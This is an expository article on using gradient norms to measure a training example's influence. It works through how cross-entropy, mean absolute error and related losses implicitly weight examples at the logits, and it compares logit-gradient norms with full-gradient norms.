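# Gradient norm as a measure of a training example's influence, and as an implicit sample weight

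## How one training example changes a network's weights

The gradient norm of a training example measures how strongly the example pushes on a neural network's weights at a given point in training. A network learns through many small corrections to its weights, and some examples contribute a lot to a correction while others contribute almost nothing. Researchers use the gradient norm to decide which examples to sample more often, which to delete from a dataset and which to suspect of being mislabeled. Calculating the full gradient takes a lot of computation for a large network, so they often calculate only the gradient at the network's outputs, which takes very little. The size of this output gradient also shows how much weight the loss function gives an example, even though nobody chose that weight.

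### Parameters, logits and loss

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, called weights or parameters. This section uses "parameters" because "weight" can also mean the importance of an example. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares training to fitting a straight line or a cubic through data points. A loss function measures how badly the network's output misses the right answer, and training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small on a training set. A separate test set then shows whether the network has learned something general or has only memorised its training data. The same principle applies to networks of any size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word).

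A classifier does not output probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits, written z. For a language model the classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, so that predicting the next token is a classification problem with a very large number of classes. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For instance, logits of (2, 1, 0) become probabilities of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three would not change the probabilities. Because the classes share a denominator, one class can gain probability only if the others lose some. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) uses this to explain why a loss can depend on the probability of the correct class alone.

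Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, does just that. If y is the example's label and p_y the probability that the network gives to it (the labelled-class probability), the loss is

ℓ = −log p_y

With the logits above, an example labelled class 1 has a loss of about 0.41, and an example labelled class 3 has a loss of about 2.41. The loss is zero only when the network puts all its probability on the label, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

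### The update

The gradient of an example's loss with respect to the network's parameters, here called the full gradient and written g, has one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to g therefore lowers the loss on that example.

Plain gradient descent averages g over the entire training set before taking a step. Training sets are usually far too large for that, as Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains, so in practice stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes each step on a small random subset, the minibatch. With b examples in the minibatch and a learning rate η that sets the step length, the update to the parameters θ is

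θ_new = θ − (η/b) Σᵢ gᵢ

Some papers leave out the division by b and write a plain sum, which only changes the scale of η. A "small" minibatch can still contain millions of tokens; the pretraining experiments in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) ramp up to 50 and 75 million.

The update adds up the examples' gradients, so one can calculate exactly what the step would have been without example i. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) multiplies each gradient in the sum by an explicit weight wᵢ. Setting wᵢ to 0 drops the example, 1 leaves it alone, and 2 counts it twice. If wᵢ stays the same but the gradient gᵢ is twice as long, the parameters move exactly as they would have with a doubled weight, so a gradient's size can be read as an implicit weight. This reading fits SGD best. Adam, the optimiser that Ilyas and Engstrom give as their language-model case, rescales the summed gradient using a running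 record of earlier ones, so an example's term no longer reaches the parameters unchanged.

### What the chain rule separates

The parameters affect the loss only by way of the logits. Nudge one parameter and every logit may shift a little; each shifted logit then changes the loss. The chain rule adds up these routes, and in matrix form it reads

g = Jᵀδ

Here δ, the logit gradient, is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its logits, with one entry per class. J, the Jacobian, has a row for each logit and a column for each parameter, and each entry is the rate at which that logit changes with that parameter. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, write the same parameter gradient as a sum over classes of the error on each logit times the gradient of that logit with respect to the parameters.

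The factor δ measures how wrong the output is, and in which direction. For cross-entropy, it equals the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label (a vector with 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere). *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as the difference between the probability the model assigned and what actually happened. Ren calls δ the "force". The factor J measures how strongly the parameters can move the logits on this input. A network can be badly wrong about an image and still produce a short gradient if no small change to its parameters moves the logits for that image much. An example that the network already gets right has a δ near zero, so its full gradient is also small unless J is very large.

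The Jacobian depends only on the input, the architecture and the current parameters, whereas δ also depends on the label and the loss function. Changing the label of a cat photograph to "dog" therefore changes δ but not the Jacobian. Replacing cross-entropy with another loss function also leaves the Jacobian unchanged, so a loss function can favour one example over another only through δ.

δ is also easier to compute than g. Once the network has made its prediction, computing δ takes one subtraction per class. Computing g for a single example requires propagating δ back through all the layers, and ordinary training code does this for the whole minibatch at once and keeps only the sum of the examples' gradients. This makes it tempting to use the length of δ in place of the length of g.

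### Three meanings of "influence"

In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) surveyed researchers' definitions of a training example's influence and found them "in places orthogonal". Three definitions come up often in discussions of gradient norms and are easy to confuse: the example's share of one update, its effect on another example's loss after one step, and how the final model would differ if the example had been left out of training.

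An example's share of one update is its term in the sum, −(η/b)gᵢ. The length of this term is η/b times the full gradient norm ‖gᵢ‖. Since η and b are the same for every example in the minibatch, ranking examples by gradient norm also ranks them by the size of their terms. For plain SGD this is exact, and it is the sense of influence that a gradient norm measures most directly. *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2019) measures an example's contribution by the size of its logit gradient δ alone, on the grounds that every parameter update flows back through the logits. That is true, but the updates also flow back through J, so the measure is accurate only to the extent that J stretches the logit gradients of different examples by similar amounts.

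The effect on another example's loss after one step asks what the update did for something else, say a test image. Call that image's own full gradient g′. If the step is small, a straight-line (first-order Taylor) approximation gives the drop in its loss due to example i as

(η/b) g′ · gᵢ

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the step lowers the other example's loss if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) checked the approximation on a small network for handwritten digits. They compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 100 test images at each step and found a correlation of 0.978. They checked whole minibatches because they saw no obvious way to divide an exact change in loss among a minibatch's examples. The linear approximation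 can be divided this way because it is a sum with one term per example.

A dot product depends on direction as well as length, so two examples with equal gradient norms can have opposite effects on the same test image. One example can also strongly affect one image and have no effect on another. Ren shows this with the same kind of digits. After a single step on a "4", the network's probabilities for a "9" shift noticeably towards the answer "4", while its probabilities for a "0" hardly move. The training example and its gradient are the same in both cases, but the "4" and the "9" share more of the parameters that the step changed than the "4" and the "0" do.

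The gradient norm still sets an upper limit on a training example's influence, because a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. Paul and colleagues base their case for gradient norms on a version of this fact: removing an example from a step changes the rate at which any other example's loss falls by at most a constant times the removed example's gradient norm. The constant depends on the other example but not on the one removed, so the limits rank training examples in the same order for every test example. Paul and colleagues also note that a small gradient norm means little influence at that step, but a large one does not guarantee a large influence, because large gradients may cancel each other.

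Outside the technical literature, most people use "influence" to mean how the final model would have changed had the example been left out. Hammoudeh and Lowd define this leave-one-out influence as the test loss of a model trained without the example minus the test loss of a model trained with it, so a positive value means that the example helped. Measuring it directly for n examples takes n + 1 complete training runs. Even those may not give a definite answer, because two runs on identical data can produce different models when the random starting parameters or the order of the data differ. Ilyas and Engstrom address this by fixing all the randomness and considering influence on one specific model.

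Duplicates show that an example's influence in this last sense can differ greatly from its share of the updates. Suppose a dataset holds two copies of the same image. At the same parameters, they have identical gradients and so change the weights equally. But Garima and colleagues observe that deleting one copy will probably not change the final model, because the other copy has the same effect, even if the two together matter a lot.

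An example's influence on the final weights also depends on when it appears in training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) removes an example from a single SGD step and tracks the resulting change in the weights to the end of the run. Every later step multiplies this change by a matrix that depends on the curvature of the loss at that point, so later training can shrink or redirect it. In the paper's example, the effect of an early text about quantum computing fades if many similar texts follow it and lasts if few do. In a language model with 410 million parameters, estimated influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose again towards the end. A gradient norm measured at one step doesn't account for how later training changes an example's effect.

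In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested how well measures taken at a single point in training predict the effect of removing data. They trained small language models on web text and arithmetic, removed subsets of the training blocks, retrained from the same checkpoint and compared the changes in loss with predictions. Dot products of gradients taken at a single checkpoint had a rank correlation near zero with the actual changes. Scores that followed the effect through each step of a short stretch of training reached 0.57 to 0.99. Lee and colleagues did not test gradient norms, but a norm discards the direction that a dot product keeps, so there is little reason to expect it to predict better. The ranking of individual blocks was also unstable across runs, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 when the seed, batch size or optimiser changed.

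### A running example

A model small enough to work through by hand makes these distinctions easier to check. It is a linear softmax classifier with three classes,

z = Wh

where h is a vector of features describing the input and W is a matrix with one row of parameters per class. The features are fixed and training changes only W. One can think of it as the last layer of a larger network with everything beneath it frozen. For this kind of model, *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) derives the gradient as prediction minus label, multiplied by the input features, so both factors of the chain rule are in plain view.

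Two training examples, A and B, both carry label 1. The feature norm is the length of h.

| Example | Label | Predicted probabilities (classes 1, 2, 3) | Feature norm ‖h‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 10 |
| B | 1 | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 2 |

The classifier already favours the right class on A, and A's features are large. On B, it gives most of its probability to class 2, and B's features are small. B has the larger error at the output, but whether it also changes W more depends on the features.

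## The gradient at the logits and the weight each loss function gives an example

The logit gradient δ puts a number on how much larger B's error is than A's. For cross-entropy, deriving it takes a few lines. Substituting the softmax formula into ℓ = −log p_y gives

ℓ = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Now increase one logit, z_k, slightly. The first term changes only if k is the labelled class, and then its derivative is −1. The derivative of the second term is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is just p_k. So the labelled class has δ_y = p_y − 1, and every other class has δ_k = p_k. With e_y for the one-hot label,

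δ = p − e_y

which many papers write as p − y. For the two examples this gives

δ_A = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1)

δ_B = (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.9, 0.6, 0.3)

The entries of δ sum to zero because the probabilities and the one-hot label each sum to one. If the logits could change independently, a descent step on B would raise the logit of class 1 and lower the other two, with class 2's falling twice as much as class 3's. B's logit gradient is exactly three times A's because both examples split the leftover probability two to one between the wrong classes.

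### L1 and L2 norms

The size of δ depends on the norm. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. The labelled class contributes 1 − p_y, and the other classes contribute their own probabilities, which also add up to 1 − p_y. Hence

‖δ‖₁ = 2(1 − p_y)

This is 0.6 for A and 1.8 for B, and it never exceeds 2. It doesn't depend on the number of classes or on how the wrong classes share their probability. Wang and colleagues chose the L1 norm in *IMAE* for this simplicity.

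The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the vector, the square root of the sum of squares:

‖δ‖₂² = (1 − p_y)² + Σ_{k≠y} p_k² = 1 − 2p_y + Σ_j p_j²

The Euclidean norm is √0.14, about 0.37, for A and √1.26, about 1.12, for B. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, use the squared norm to estimate gradient size for each token a language model generates. This takes little extra compute because the forward pass already supplies every number needed. Squaring keeps the order of examples but exaggerates the ratios between them. B's squared norm is nine times A's, while both of its unsquared norms are three times A's.

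At a fixed p_y, the L2 norm is larger when one wrong class holds most of the remaining probability. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved limits that for K classes amount to

√(K/(K−1)) · (1 − p_y) ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √2 · (1 − p_y)

The norm reaches the lower limit when the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, and the upper limit when a single wrong class has all of it. B's wrong classes have a total probability of 0.9, so its norm could be anywhere from 1.10 to 1.27. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the two limits are equal. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the lower limit is almost exactly 1 − p_y, and two tokens with the same p_y can differ in L2 norm by a factor of up to 1.41.

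The choice of norm can therefore reverse the order of two examples only if their values of 1 − p_y are within that factor of each other. Suppose a language model gives one target token a probability of 0.5 and assigns the remaining 0.5 to a single alternative. It gives another target token 0.4 and spreads the remaining 0.6 over thousands of alternatives. The L1 norms are 1.0 and 1.2, so the second token ranks higher. The L2 norms are about 0.71 and 0.60, so the first ranks higher. For target tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the choice of norm hardly matters. L1 is convenient for comparing loss functions, and L2 suits comparisons with the full gradient, whose length is usually measured with the L2 norm.

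### Losses that depend only on the labelled-class probability

Several rivals of cross-entropy share its dependence on p_y alone. Write such a loss as f(p_y), where f falls as p_y rises. Under softmax, p_y changes with its own logit at the rate p_y(1 − p_y) and with any other logit z_k at the rate −p_y p_k. Multiplying these rates by the slope of the loss, f′(p_y), gives

δ_f = −f′(p_y) · p_y · (p − e_y)

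The vector in brackets is the logit gradient of cross-entropy. The factor in front of it is never negative, so the losses in this family differ only in the size of the logit gradient, not its direction. The L1 weight is that factor times 2(1 − p_y). *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) states the same rule for fine-tuning language models, but its lemma has the opposite sign because it gives the descent direction.

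Three alternatives to cross-entropy come up repeatedly in work on mislabeled data. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the sum of |p_k − e_k| over the classes, where e_k is the label's entry for class k. This sum is 2(1 − p_y), which equals cross-entropy's L1 weight, and many papers drop the 2. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) introduced generalised cross-entropy, which is (1 − p_y^q)/q for some q between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals 1 − p_y at q = 1. The third alternative is (1 − p_y)². *Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting* (Wang, Kodirov and colleagues, 2019) derived the weight curves below. The last three columns of the table give the L1 weight at three values of p_y.

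| Loss | Factor on cross-entropy's δ | L1 weight | Peak at p_y = | p_y = 0.01 | p_y = 0.5 | p_y = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −log p_y | 1 | 2(1 − p_y) | 0 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 0.020 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | p_y^0.7 | 2p_y^0.7(1 − p_y) | 0.41 | 0.079 | 0.62 | 0.020 |
| (1 − p_y)² | 2p_y(1 − p_y) | 4p_y(1 − p_y)² | 0.33 | 0.039 | 0.50 | 0.0004 |
| Mean absolute error, 1 − p_y | p_y | 2p_y(1 − p_y) | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.020 |

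All four losses give little weight to an example that the network already gets right with near certainty, but they differ in how they weight examples it gets badly wrong. Lowering p_y from 0.5 to 0.01 nearly doubles the weight under cross-entropy and divides it by 25 under MAE. This difference reverses the order of A and B, whose weights are 0.6 and 1.8 under cross-entropy but 0.42 and 0.18 under MAE.

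The shape of f determines roughly where the peak falls. Li and colleagues proved that the gradient on the labelled logit is largest at or below p_y = 0.5 for a convex loss, whose slope flattens as p_y grows, and at or above 0.5 for a concave loss. The L1 weight is exactly twice the size of this gradient entry, so it peaks at the same p_y. MAE is linear in p_y, so it is both convex and concave, and its peak is at 0.5. Raising the exponent q above 1 makes the loss concave. At q = 10 the peak is at about 0.91, and an example with p_y = 0.99 has roughly 18 times the weight of one with p_y = 0.5.

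Differences in how papers define MAE can cause confusion when comparing them. The IMAE paper keeps a factor of 2 in MAE and gets a weight of 4p_y(1 − p_y), while *Derivative Manipulation*, by the same four researchers, drops it and gets 2p_y(1 − p_y). With plain SGD, the extra factor has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, and the ratio between any two examples' weights stays the same.

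The more important difference is that *Derivative Manipulation* uses the name "mean square error" for (1 − p_y)², while squared error for classification usually adds up the squared errors of all the classes. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) writes this sum as ‖p‖² + 1 − 2p_y, which is also the squared L2 norm of cross-entropy's δ. The term ‖p‖² depends on how probability is divided among the wrong classes, so this loss falls outside the family above and its gradient can point in a different direction. For B, the logit gradient of (1 − p_y)² is (−0.162, 0.108, 0.054), and that of the full squared error is (−0.252, 0.288, −0.036). The last entry is now negative, so a descent step would raise the logit of class 3, even though it is a wrong class. This happens because a sum of squares penalises wrong probability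 more when it is concentrated on one class. With only two classes, the full squared error is 2(1 − p_y)², so the two losses differ only by a factor of 2.

### Why a large loss need not mean a large gradient

At p_y = 0.01, the loss 1 − p_y is 0.99, almost its maximum, but the L1 weight is about 0.02. At p_y = 0.5, the loss is about half as large and the weight is 25 times greater. The gradient depends on how fast the loss changes with the logits, so it can be small even where the loss is high.

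The flatness comes from softmax. A small increase in the labelled logit raises p_y at the rate p_y(1 − p_y), which is 0.25 at p_y = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p_y = 0.01. The slope of MAE is constant in p_y, so its gradient at the labelled logit is proportional to this rate. The slope of cross-entropy has size 1/p_y, which is 100 at p_y = 0.01, and this cancels the factor p_y in the softmax rate, leaving 1 − p_y.

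Even under cross-entropy, loss and gradient are not proportional. If p_y drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the L1 weight rises only from 1.98 to just under 2. The two measures rank examples identically, but an outlier that dominates the average loss need not dominate the average gradient.

Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a truncated loss, which is constant when p_y is below a threshold (0.5 in their experiments). B would then have the highest possible loss but a gradient of exactly zero. They note that most examples begin training below such a threshold, so the truncated loss would at first discard most of the data.

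Researchers can explain how a loss behaves on wrong labels from its values or from its gradient. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, made the original case for MAE from loss values alone. They call a loss symmetric if, for any prediction, its values for all K possible labels add up to the same constant. MAE is symmetric, since the values of 1 − p_y add up to K − 1, but cross-entropy is not. If random errors turn each label into any of the others with equal probability, the expected symmetric loss on the noisy labels is a rescaled and shifted copy of the expected loss on the clean ones, so the same model minimises both as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K.

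Wang and Kodirov's group call it misleading to reason from loss values, because only the gradient reaches the network. Their objection doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns where the minimum lies. But the theorem doesn't show which examples move the parameters during training, or whether training gets near the minimum.

### The dispute over mean absolute error

Zhang and Sabuncu did look at gradients, and came to a conclusion that others have contested. They wrote the full gradient of an example as

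−(1/p_y) · ∇_θ p_y for cross-entropy

−∇_θ p_y for mean absolute error

where ∇_θ p_y is the gradient of the labelled-class probability with respect to the parameters. Comparing only the factors in front, 1/p_y and 1, they concluded that cross-entropy puts more emphasis on difficult examples, whereas MAE "treats every sample equally". The claim spread. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), for one, repeats it as the reason MAE tolerates wrong labels.

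The full title of the IMAE paper by Wang and colleagues states that mean absolute error (MAE) does not treat examples equally. MAE's derivative with respect to p_y is the same for every example, but that would make the treatment equal only if ∇_θ p_y also had the same length for every example, and it does not. The parameters affect p_y through the logits, and softmax contributes the factor p_y(1 − p_y) discussed above. Differentiating the loss with respect to the logits gives a weight of 4p_y(1 − p_y), so MAE gives the most weight to examples with p_y near 0.5, which the paper calls uncertain examples.

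In a later analysis, Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, reach the same verdict by a different route. They define a margin, the labelled logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of the other logits:

Δ = z_y − log Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j)

The probability p_y depends on the logits only through Δ, so the gradient of any loss f(p_y) is a scalar times the gradient of Δ. The gradient of Δ always has an L1 norm of 2, so the L1 norm of the loss gradient varies only with the size of the scalar, which is p_y(1 − p_y) for MAE. The L2 norm also varies with how the predicted probability is spread over the wrong classes, which is a good reason to prefer L1 for weight curves.

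At the logits, then, the claim of equal treatment is wrong for MAE but right for the multi-class unhinged loss, which Lemire Paquin and colleagues study. This loss is the average of all the logits minus the labelled logit. It is linear in the logits, so its δ doesn't change with the prediction. With three classes and label 1, δ is (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), with an L1 norm of 4/3 for both A and B. Lemire Paquin and colleagues remark that most earlier papers took the unhinged loss to be equivalent to MAE, and Zhang and Sabuncu do equate the two.

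The disagreement matters in practice because each side uses its reading to explain why MAE often trains badly. Zhang and Sabuncu trained on correctly labelled images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With MAE, the best test accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data was 38.29%, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven passes. They attribute MAE's poor result to its lack of emphasis on difficult examples.

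The IMAE paper attributes MAE's underfitting to a weight curve that varies too little. If p_y were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of the weights would be 0.09 for MAE and 0.33 for cross-entropy, so most examples would count almost the same under MAE. This is close to the view the paper set out to refute, that MAE treats examples equally. The comparison also depends on scale, because dropping the factor of 2 from MAE cuts its variance to about 0.02 without changing the ratio of weights between any two examples. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes the effect of scale and gives a much smaller gap, with 0.45 for MAE and 0.58 for cross-entropy.

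Ou and Zhang have a better explanation, which follows from the weight curve. An untrained network gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K. The starting weight under MAE is therefore about 0.18 with 10 classes and 0.02 with 100, compared with 1.8 and 1.98 under cross-entropy. If MAE starts with hardly any gradient when there are many classes, it should fit a 10-class problem and fail on a 100-class one. With clean labels, Ou and Zhang measured MAE's training accuracy at 98.67% on CIFAR-10 and 10.32% on CIFAR-100, while cross-entropy exceeded 99.9% on both. Losses that had underfitted badly became competitive once Ou and Zhang adapted the weight curve to the number of classes. Zhang and Sabuncu's higher figure for MAE on CIFAR-100 is probably partly due to their optimiser, Adam, which compensates for uniformly small gradients.

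More recent work describes MAE similarly. Lemire Paquin and colleagues attribute its robustness to smaller gradients on misclassified examples, and *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as difficult to optimise.

### Same example or different examples

The two sides get the same ratios when they compare two losses on one example, despite their disagreement. Zhang and Sabuncu use parameter gradients and find that generalised cross-entropy multiplies an example's cross-entropy gradient by p_y^q. *Derivative Manipulation* uses logit gradients and has the same factor.

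They agree because the Jacobian J does not depend on the loss. If a loss has the logit gradient δ_f = s · δ, where δ is that of cross-entropy and s is a number, then

g_f = Jᵀ(s · δ) = s · Jᵀδ = s · g

Every entry of the full gradient is multiplied by the same factor s, so any norm of the gradient is too. This holds exactly for any network, regardless of its depth or the example's features. Replacing cross-entropy with MAE therefore multiplies A's full gradient by 0.7 and B's by 0.1.

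The result holds when the two losses are compared at the same parameters. Two networks trained with different losses soon have different parameters, so J and p_y also differ between them. The result also requires the two logit gradients to point in the same direction. The full squared error changes the direction of δ as well as its length, and J may stretch the new direction by a different amount.

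A and B each have their own Jacobian, so B's weight under cross-entropy is exactly three times A's only at the logits. The claim that MAE gives the most weight to examples near p_y = 0.5 also holds exactly only there.

One can still calculate exactly how changing the loss alters the balance between two examples. Switching from cross-entropy to MAE shrinks B's gradient to a tenth and A's to seven tenths, so it divides the ratio of B's full gradient norm to A's by seven, whatever that ratio was. The unknown Jacobians cancel. A weight curve therefore describes what a new loss changes more reliably than it ranks examples under any one loss.

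### Other outputs and softer labels

In regression, the network outputs a number z and the target is a number t. The squared error ½(z − t)² has δ = z − t, which is again prediction minus target, but its size has no upper limit. A target that is off by 100 gives a δ 100 times as large as one that is off by 1. The absolute error |z − t| has a δ of +1 or −1 however large the miss, so it gives every example equal weight at the output. This doesn't hold in classification, because softmax comes between the logits and the error.

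Some classifiers can give an example several labels, such as "beach" and "dog" for the same photograph. They pass each logit separately through a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and sum the binary cross-entropy over the labels. Then δ_k = σ(z_k) − y_k, where y_k is 1 if label k applies and 0 if it doesn't. The entries of δ no longer have to sum to zero, and the L1 norm can approach the number of labels, so an example with many wrong labels can have far more weight than one with a single wrong label.

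A soft label replaces the one-hot vector with a set of probabilities, which may come from a larger network or from moving some of the original label's probability to the other classes. The derivation at the start of the section holds for any target t whose entries sum to one, and gives δ = p − t. The gradient is therefore zero only when the prediction matches the target, so a network that is certain of the right class still gets a nonzero gradient. With a target of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), A's δ becomes (−0.2, 0.15, 0.05) and its L1 norm falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) would have δ = (0.08, −0.04, −0.04), so a descent step would make the network less confident.

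### Softmax temperature

Dividing the logits by a temperature T before the softmax changes the weights too. High temperatures flatten the probabilities and low ones sharpen them. For cross-entropy with a one-hot label the logit gradient becomes

δ = (p − e_y) / T

where p is the prediction at temperature T. The 1/T in front affects all examples alike, but the change in p does not. The table keeps the logits of A and B fixed and changes only the temperature.

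| Temperature | p_y of A | p_y of B | L1 weight of A | L1 weight of B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 3.91 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.1 |

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Heated-Up Softmax Embedding*, found the same pattern in the gradients at a network's last layer of features. At low temperatures, misclassified examples had very large gradients and correctly classified ones had tiny gradients. At high temperatures, the gradients were similar in size for all examples. They therefore started training at a low or medium temperature, so that the network quickly corrected its mistakes, and then raised the temperature so that the features of correctly classified examples kept changing too.

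A lower learning rate can offset the 1/T factor but cannot restore the relative weights that examples had before the temperature changed. In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of network at different temperatures and found that test performance depended strongly on temperature, with the best value often far from the usual 1. They attribute this to differences in how training proceeds. Temperature also changes training in ways other than through example weights, so their result does not isolate the effect of those weights.

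When the targets are soft, a high temperature shrinks the gradient further. In distillation, a small network learns to match the probabilities of a large one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) applies the same temperature T to both networks, so the logit gradient is the difference between their predictions divided by T. As T grows, both predictions approach equal probabilities for all classes, so their difference also shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and the gradient shrinks as 1/T². With a one-hot label, the difference p − e_y stays large, so the gradient shrinks only as 1/T. The paper therefore multiplies the soft-label loss by T² when combining it with an ordinary cross-entropy loss at temperature 1, which keeps the balance between the two losses roughly the same when T changes.

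## When the logit gradient norm tracks the full gradient norm

Ranking examples by the length of δ gives the same order as ranking them by the length of g only if the Jacobian treats the examples roughly alike. How alike they must be follows from the chain rule. A vector's squared length is its dot product with itself, so g = Jᵀδ gives

‖g‖² = δᵀJJᵀδ

The matrix JJᵀ has one row and one column per class, however many parameters the network has. Row k of J is ψ_k, the gradient of logit k with respect to the parameters, so the entry of JJᵀ in row k and column l is the dot product ψ_k · ψ_l. The diagonal entries measure how strongly the parameters can move each logit, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much two logits tend to move together.

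### Bounds and the condition for proportionality

Because JJᵀ is symmetric, there are K perpendicular directions among the logits that it stretches without turning. The stretch factors are σ_1², …, σ_K², where the σ_k are the singular values of J. If a_k is the component of δ along direction k, then

‖δ‖² = Σ_k a_k²

‖g‖² = Σ_k σ_k² a_k²

Replacing every σ_k with the smallest one can only lower the second sum, and replacing every σ_k with the largest can only raise it. Hence

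σ_min ‖δ‖ ≤ ‖g‖ ≤ σ_max ‖δ‖

Each example has its own Jacobian, and so its own lower and upper bounds on the full gradient norm. One example is certain to have a longer full gradient than another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. If the singular values of every example's Jacobian lay between 5 and 15, one logit gradient would have to be more than three times as long as another to guarantee the order. Comparing two lower bounds doesn't show which full gradient is longer, although *ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers an order of language-model tokens from a lower bound alone.

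The two norms are exactly proportional if JJᵀ = cI with the same number c for every example, since then ‖g‖ = √c · ‖δ‖. Softmax cross-entropy needs less than this, because the entries of its δ sum to zero. It is enough that

vᵀJJᵀv = c‖v‖² for every v whose entries sum to zero

again with the same c for every example. To see what this relaxes, suppose each ψ_k is a shared vector u plus a part r_k of its own. The full gradient is Σ_k δ_k ψ_k, and since the δ_k sum to zero, u cancels and leaves Σ_k δ_k r_k. The logits can therefore share any component at all without disturbing the proportionality. With two classes, every sum-zero vector lies along (1, −1), so the only remaining requirement is that ψ_1 − ψ_2 has the same length for every example.

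This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because each example has only one δ at a given moment, and only the factor by which J stretches that vector matters.

Paul and colleagues give a similar condition for replacing their GraNd score with their EL2N score. GraNd is an example's full gradient norm averaged over several training runs, and EL2N is the same average for the L2 norm of δ. The condition is that the ψ_k are roughly orthogonal and similar in size across both logits and examples. Orthogonality makes the off-diagonal entries of JJᵀ zero, similar size across logits makes the diagonal entries equal, and similar size across examples makes c the same for every example. Softmax doesn't require full orthogonality, because any component shared by all the ψ_k cancels.

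Paul and colleagues write that the approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs (passes through the training data). They support this with experiments that compare networks trained on the subsets each score selects. This evidence is indirect, because two scores can select equally useful subsets without ranking the examples similarly. Paul and colleagues also cite Fort and Ganguli, who found that the logit gradients averaged over examples are nearly orthogonal between classes throughout training, but individual examples may still differ from that average.

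Orthogonality is likely to fail between classes that resemble each other. Suppose the ψ vectors for "cat", "dog" and "truck" all have length 1, the first two have a dot product of 0.9, and "truck" is orthogonal to both. If the network splits its probability on a cat photograph evenly between cat and dog, δ is (−0.5, 0.5, 0), with a length of 0.71, but the full gradient norm is only √0.05, or 0.22. If it splits the probability evenly between cat and truck instead, δ has the same length and the full gradient norm is also 0.71. The gradient is shorter in the cat and dog case because most parameter changes that raise the cat logit also raise the dog logit, so few of them help to tell the two apart.

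### The linear case

In the running example, z = Wh, logit k depends only on row k of W, and its gradient with respect to that row is h. The ψ_k are therefore exactly orthogonal and all have length ‖h‖, so JJᵀ = ‖h‖²I and

‖g‖ = ‖δ‖ · ‖h‖

The full gradient norm is 0.37 × 10, or about 3.7, for A and 1.12 × 2, or about 2.2, for B. B has three times A's logit gradient norm but a smaller full gradient, so A changes W more even though the classifier already gets A right. The linear model meets every part of the condition except the requirement that c be the same for all examples, because c is 100 for A and 4 for B. B's full gradient would be larger if A's feature vector were less than three times as long as B's.

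A bias term, which adds a trainable constant to each logit, acts like an extra feature that always equals 1. It adds 1 to ‖h‖², which hardly changes A's norm but raises B's from 2.2 to 2.5.

Most deep classifiers end in a linear layer, whose gradient norm is exactly ‖δ‖‖h‖. Squared gradient norms add up across layers, so this product is also a lower bound on the gradient norm of the whole network. It takes almost no extra computation, because the forward pass already produces h. When feature norms vary a lot between examples, the product is clearly a better measure than ‖δ‖ alone.

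### From an upper bound to a ranking

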